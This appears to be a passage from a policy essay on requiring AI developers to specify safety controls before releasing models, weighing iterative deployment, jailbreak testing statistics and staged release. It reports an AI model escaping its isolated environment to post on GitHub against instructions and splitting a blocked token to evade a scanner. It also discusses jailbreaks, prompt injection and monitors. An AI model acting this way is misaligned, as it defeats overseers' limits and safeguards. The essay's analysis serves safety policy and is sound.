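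The June draft, the Great American AI Act, was better in this respect. It would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and let CAISI charge fees and hire technical experts outside normal federal pay limits. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill does not mention CAISI. It also says that CAISI has too few resources and recently lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. A new office would have to compete with AI companies for similar experts.

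Licensed verification organisations could supply some of the missing expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would check their independence and methods, and could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. But the developer would choose its verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies are large enough to need a verifier, so each client matters more. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning verifiers and paying them from fees.

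In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require independent evaluations and to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Developers could still draft the controls if the government made the final decision, as the FDA does in its De Novo process for new medical devices. The letter is a reason to reject any version of the rule in which the company also approves its own draft.

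### What a statutory clause would have to define

Most of the difficulty lies in the definitions, and the operative clause could be short: a developer may not release a model with a novel capability until it has filed a control statement and the agency has either accepted it or let 30 days pass without a reasoned objection.

*Novel capability.* The law should treat a capability as novel if the controls on earlier systems do not cover its hazards. Computing power can help determine which developers must check this, provided officials can lower the threshold as well as raise it. A developer above the threshold should have to treat a significant new capability as novel unless it can show that existing controls are enough. The law must also specify whether a hazard still counts once rival models create it. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial model. It excludes information that people can get from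 a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a rival chatbot's answers would not trigger the exclusion.

*Hazard.* Congress would have to choose how much potential harm should trigger a review. A threshold of 50 casualties in one incident would keep the number of reviews small, but it would leave out fraud by browsing agents and the effects of flattery on vulnerable users. A lower threshold would cover many more products and require a larger agency. Officials should be able to add new kinds of hazard without a new statute.

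Each significant widening of access should count as a release, including publication of the weights. Outside testing should not count, as long as the tester has specified how it will contain the model. The law also needs to cover abilities that people discover after release. It could require the developer to file a control statement or restrict access to the ability within a few days.

In a control statement, the developer should explain, for each hazard, what the control is meant to stop, what it may let through, which attackers the developer assumes it will face, and which test supports each important assumption. The developer should also name the result that would lead it to tighten the control or withdraw the model. The agency needs the full statement, and the public needs a version without the details that would help attackers.

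Adequate evidence should include, at a minimum, an attempt by someone independent of the developer to defeat the control under realistic conditions. The agency should publish what it expects for each common hazard, including how many attempts an attacker gets. If it objects to a statement, it should have to identify the missing control or test so that the developer knows what to fix.

*Consequences.* A developer without an adequate statement should still be able to release the model to the users, or with the functions, it can specify controls for. The penalty for releasing more than that should exceed what the developer could expect to earn from it. A fine of $1 million a day is probably too small, since that is $365 million a year and the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act have revenues in the billions. The law should punish false statements separately, so that an honest developer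 whose control fails is not treated like one that lied.

Developers will need to replace controls quickly when attackers find a weakness, and to loosen those that block too much harmless work. They could tighten a control at once and notify the agency afterwards. Before loosening one, they should have to test the replacement with harmful requests and show that it protects against the hazard at least as well.

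## The objection that controls can only be learned through use

A clause like this one works only if developers can find out which controls a model needs before they release it. The main objection to the specification rule is that they often can't. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Some hazards appear only when people use a product for real purposes.
2. Nobody can specify a control for a hazard that nobody knows about.
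3. Nothing short of open release gives developers the experience they need.
4. The harm people suffer while developers learn is tolerable.

If all four are true, a developer that waits until it can specify the controls will learn nothing while it waits, and the public will go without the product for no gain in safety. Whether they are true depends a good deal on the hazard.

### Where the objection comes from

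David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Cities could easily have planned around cars when cars were rare, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or traffic jams. By the time these problems were apparent, millions of people depended on driving.

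This dilemma of control only partly supports the objection. It implies that a list of controls written before release will be incomplete, but also that a developer may find it hard to add the missing controls later. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The timing assumption fits some AI releases better than others. Late control was easy when OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but no developer can take back weights that people have downloaded.

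According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge recommended keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He did not think people should release things and see what happens, and he thought that experience with similar technologies could prevent big mistakes with a new one. The Boeing 787's battery is an example, since electric car researchers already knew that a fault in one cell could spread.

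The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more hostile to rules like this one. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written shortly after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of anything are unreliable, and a regulator that forbids them leaves nothing to improve on. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another.

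In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, with resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm. He favoured resilience in most cases. In a review of the book, Short (1990, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*) explains that Wildavsky accepted anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

That exception covers many of the hazards a developer would have to specify controls for. Anthropic could predict that criminals would ask Mythos Preview for exploits, and it knew that classifiers and vetted access would make them harder to get. The rule is also less strict than the standard Wildavsky attacked, because a developer doesn't have to prove that nothing will go wrong.

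OpenAI calls its policy of learning from use "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it once expected AI to become powerful in a sudden jump, which made it sensible to treat existing systems with great caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. The company argues that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

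Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports that he worries the statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The specification rule puts the burden of proof on the developer instead.

OpenAI's own example, the language model GPT-2, shows little contrast between caution and learning from use. The company cites its initial decision to withhold GPT-2 as the old, cautious approach, but its 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describes a staged release. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. According to Solaiman, the process took nine months.

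### Hazards that appear only in use

There is good evidence that tests miss things. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, gives several reasons. Benchmarks cover the abilities that researchers already know about. Laboratory conditions may not resemble an office or a school. A test of "fairness" may measure something else. Some effects, such as job losses, occur in society, so a test of the model alone can't detect them.

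OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example. The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, although the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub.

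In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. OpenAI's existing tests, which used shorter tasks, had not revealed this behaviour.

These failures support the claim that ordinary testing is not enough. They are weaker evidence that only real use would have revealed the problems, because the GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation. A longer, more varied set of tests might have exposed that problem earlier.

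Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, distinguishes three causes of missed hazards: a lack of care, ignorance that nobody could reasonably have overcome, and indeterminacy, where the outcome depends on things people have not yet done. The GPT-4o episode involved at least two of these. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but no release test for it, which looks like a lack of care. The growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice was closer to indeterminacy, because it depended on what millions of people chose to do.

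Problems caused by carelessness don't justify releasing first, because more careful work beforehand would have prevented them. Van de Poel admits that it can be hard to tell afterwards whether carelessness caused a problem. A developer has an incentive to describe its carelessness as ignorance, so a regulator should ask what the developer already knew and which tests it decided not to run.

### What a thousand hours without a failure prove

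Even careful tests are small compared with public use. By the rule of three, if no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

To see why, suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failure. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *p* rises, and the upper limit is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use this formula when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect, and regulators expect them to.

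Before Anthropic released Fable 5, paid testers searched for a universal jailbreak for more than 1,000 hours and found none. If each hour is an independent trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3% an hour. A million hours of similar attempts could then produce up to 3,000 failures. To lower that limit to one failure in a million hours, Anthropic would have needed three million hours of testing without a failure, which is a year's work for about 1,500 full-time testers.

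The figure of 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The figure also depends on how thoroughly the testers searched. When a treatment is reported to have no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. The same questions apply to tests for jailbreaks.

The formula's assumptions don't hold when attackers adapt. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. They also share what they find. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the success rate for everyone else can jump from nearly zero to nearly 100% and stay there until the developer blocks it. In that case, a million hours would contain one discovery that people repeat as often as they like, rather than 3,000 separate failures.

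Testers' hours are not fully independent either. A team that spends 1,000 hours on variations of the same few ideas learns less than it would from 1,000 independent attempts, so the real upper limit is higher than 0.3%. The rule of three works better for accidents, such as an agent entering the wrong date in a form, because forms don't change in response to the agent's mistakes.

Researchers can learn more from a small test than whether anything failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model had refused it. They then measured how quickly the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, and extended the trend to larger sets of questions.

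Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −6 and −4. In the model Jones and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in questions shrinks the logarithm to the same fraction of its previous size, here two-thirds. The riskiest question in 10,000 would then be at about −2.67, or one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 at about −1.78, or one in 60. A developer could see from 1,000 harmless answers that it would probably have a problem at 100,000.

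When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the misuse cases. In their tests of the riskiest question, the forecast was too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test, and that attackers do not adapt. It is therefore useful for finding rare failures before release, but it does not replace testing by people who try to defeat the safeguards.

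### Controls for hazards nobody has identified

Many controls work without detailed knowledge of the danger, although nobody can write a filter for a specific danger they have never thought of. The air locks in a high-containment laboratory kept bacteria in, whatever the foreign DNA they carried did. An AI agent with no access to its user's bank account cannot empty it, whatever instructions an attacker hides in a web page.

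OpenAI took a similar approach with its long-running model. It built a monitor that reviews the model's work as a whole for signs that the model is getting round a limit, and that can pause the session and alert the user. The monitor does not need a list of every trick, but it does need some general description of what getting round a limit looks like.

Developers can partly specify even resilience. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) treats introducing any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society, and lists 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. Several of them are ways to prepare for surprises. Those in charge should monitor the results, be able and willing to stop, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and avoid weakening society's ability to recover. He took the last of these from Wildavsky.

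A developer can turn these conditions into specified controls, for instance by promising to keep the previous version ready and restore it for all users within 24 hours if something goes wrong. In the 2023 chapter, van de Poel also suggests that AI systems store earlier versions of themselves so that people can revert if a system develops in a bad direction.

General controls block a lot of harmless use, as biologists found with Fable 5, and do little about harm that builds up slowly in conversations that a developer wants to allow. Isolation does nothing about growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, and a monitor won't detect it unless somebody has decided to measure it. The objection that a developer cannot specify a control before knowing about the harm is largely right for hazards like this.

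Trying harder to imagine hazards helps only up to a point. Van de Poel warns that anticipation can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume everything on the planet. A control statement might similarly describe a robot uprising in detail but leave out a more likely problem, such as a model flattering its users.

### Learning without an open release

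The weakest of the four claims is that only open release gives developers the experience they need. One of van de Poel's conditions is that an experiment on society should begin only when there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, such as laboratory or field tests. Another is that those in charge should increase its scale deliberately, to limit harm and to learn more. He accepts that some surprises will remain, so his argument concerns how to introduce a technology and is not a reason to ban it.

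A company can learn a lot from its own staff's use of a model, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. After the failures, OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new tests based on what had happened. It found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. It then replayed some of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

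OpenAI reasonably presents this as a success for iterative deployment. But the company learned these lessons before it gave the public access, so the episode is evidence against the need for open release. Internal use also has risks, since the model managed to post on a public website.

Developers can also use experience from an earlier product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took people's conversations with a previous OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. Safety tests often don't resemble real requests, and models can often recognise them as tests. This method avoids both problems. The Decoder reports that the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

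Replaying old conversations still relies on an earlier release, which a developer had to make without this kind of evidence. It is also least useful for the products the specification rule is mainly meant for. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, old conversations will contain few requests for it, and they cannot show how people will react to the new model's answers. The method should work well for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery but badly for a sudden improvement in a model's ability to write exploits.

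A developer can learn about new abilities by giving access to a limited group. Under structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Toby Shevlane, people use a model only through an interface that lets the developer enforce its rules, watch for misuse and withdraw access. A developer can also learn by trying out safeguards on a weaker model first, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

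Limits on access can fail if a model's weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days later. A staged release therefore needs good security as well as a small number of users.

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a product under supervision, with a limited number of people and for a limited time, and may relax some rules if the company follows an agreed plan. The FDA's pilot for digital health devices works similarly. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. A company that follows its plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the act but remains liable for damage to other people.

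A sandbox fits the specification rule well because the company has to state its temporary controls before the trial begins. Its main limitation is that volunteers may be more careful than ordinary users and are unlikely to include criminals. Companies can also use sandboxes to avoid the rules. Mollen describes sandboxes as a tool for promoting innovation and notes that the AI Act exempts real-world research from many of its requirements.

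Small trials also miss rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has a 90% chance of finding no cases. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This is a good argument for large trials, but not for giving the product to everybody at once. In a trial of 30,000 users, about three people would be harmed before the developer could react, compared with about 50,000 in a release to 500 million people, the number who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

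Widening access in steps saves those people only if somebody recognises the first cases in time. Some things can also be learned only from something close to full release. A trial with 30,000 people can't show how habits change once a whole society uses a product, or how a model will interact with other companies' tools that don't exist yet.

### Who bears the harm

The claim that the harm is tolerable is partly moral. Wildavsky argued that avoiding risk also hurts people. Expensive energy, for instance, is worst for the poor, who need cheap resources to improve their lives. He thought the real question was who should bear which risks, and that question applies to AI too. If a regulator delays a model that finds software flaws, a hospital may keep running software that the model would have helped repair.

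According to Short, Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and pays little attention to how they are distributed. An AI company that releases a browsing agent early gets revenue and useful data, while a customer only loses money if a thief uses the agent to empty their account. Mollen adds that companies may keep what they learn from such releases to themselves. The public should at least have access to the findings if it takes the risk.

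Short also questions Wildavsky's view of how societies become safer. People discovered many hazards through scientific study and careful monitoring, not simply by using products and noticing problems. Open release without good monitoring can cause a lot of harm and produce very little knowledge, as it did in Britain's market for CBD products.

Medicine has long had rules for experiments on people. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues that generative AI is a constant experiment on people without comparable checks. Medicine usually requires each participant's informed consent, but van de Poel thinks this cannot work for most technologies. A developer cannot identify everyone its product might affect, and if it could, any one of them could veto a product that would help millions. Sometimes nobody has the information a person would need to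 consent.

Van de Poel therefore proposes that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, he adds that participants should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. He also calls for extra protection for vulnerable people, fair sharing of benefits and dangers, and compensation for victims of harm that cannot be undone.

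By these standards, early release is easiest to defend when the harm is small and reversible and falls on people who chose to use the product. Someone who tries an unreliable writing assistant can stop using it, but when an AI-written exploit shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients never agreed to take part and cannot withdraw.

### Which premises hold for which hazards

| Hazard | Does it appear only in use? | Is it impossible to specify a control in advance? | Does learning about it require open release? | Is the harm tolerable in the meantime? |
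|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that help people write exploits | Partly; testers find some | No; a developer can block the subject | No; outsiders can search before release | No, if the target is a hospital or power grid |
| Prompt injection in browsing agents | No; developers knew about it | No; they can limit sites and logins | No; a pilot can cover many sites and requests | Only if the agent's access is narrow |
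| Agents that work around their limits | Partly | No; isolation and monitoring help | No; internal use revealed it | No |
| Obvious flattery | No; OpenAI could have tested for it | No | No | Mostly, if the company can restore the old version |
| Slow dependence, or new habits of use | Largely | Largely | Often | For many users, but not for vulnerable ones |
| Rare accidents | Only on a large scale | Partly | No; access can widen in steps | Yes, if each accident is minor |
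| Gene drives, or published weights of a dangerous model | Partly | Partly | Yes, to see the full effects | No |

The objection holds only if all four premises are true of the same hazard, which seldom happens. The closest cases are dependence that develops slowly and new habits of use. Requiring a complete list of controls for these hazards would delay a product without making it much safer. It would be better to require the developer to specify what it will measure, how often it will check, and what result would lead it to change or withdraw the product.

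Only a full release of a gene drive would show all its effects, but nobody could undo that release. When a release can't be undone, the need to learn from use is a reason for more caution, unless the expected benefit is very large.

### When waiting pays

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what a developer can learn before release. Waiting pays when the fall in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the disaster's cost, is greater than the benefit lost through the delay. If *p*₀ is the chance of disaster with immediate release, *p*₁ is the chance after waiting, *D* is the cost of the disaster, *b* is the product's benefit per month and *t* is the delay in months, the condition is:

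(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D* > *b* × *t*

Suppose a model would bring $100 million of benefit a month, and a three-month delay would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 2%. The delay would give up $300 million of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if 3% of the disaster's cost is more than $300 million. The disaster would therefore have to cost over $10 billion.

The break-even point changes quickly with the assumptions:

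| Situation | Benefit lost | Fall in the chance of disaster | Waiting pays if the disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | 3 units | 3 percentage points | 100 units |
| One-year delay, with the same result | 12 units | 3 percentage points | 400 units |
| Three months, but the developer learns little | 3 units | 0.5 percentage points | 600 units |
| Three months, with a safe pilot that provides half the benefit | 1.5 units | 3 percentage points | 50 units |
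| Three months, and the developer learns nothing | 3 units | None | Waiting never pays |

If developers can learn what they need to know only through open release, even an enormous possible disaster would not justify a delay, because waiting would only postpone the same risk. The objection therefore depends heavily on the claim that only open release can teach them this. If outside testers, volunteers or the company's own staff can help reduce the risk, the size of the possible disaster matters, and for the worst hazards it can easily outweigh a few months of benefits.

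A supporter of iterative deployment could reply that the calculation leaves out later models. If people learn from public use of today's model how to prevent a disaster with next year's, a delay now could make that disaster more likely. This is a serious point, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ should include the effect on later systems. But the reply again depends on the assumption that people could not learn the same thing from a limited release. It is also less convincing if a competitor's model, or the developer's own next one, will arrive before anyone has had time to apply what they learned.

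In practice nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 2%. This is why Van de Poel left the usual comparison of risks and benefits out of his conditions and asks only whether it is reasonable to expect some benefit to society. The calculation is still useful for identifying what a developer should have to explain. A company that wants to release a model without specified controls should say what it expects to learn from the public and why it could not learn this from a smaller group.

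A company developing a browsing agent might say it needs to see how the agent copes with the variety of sites people visit. It can learn much of that from a trial with a thousand volunteers and limited permissions. A three-month pilot of that size would not show how a chatbot changes people's friendships over several years. A company that needed to know this would have a good case for a wider release, provided it had arranged to measure those changes before the first user signed up.
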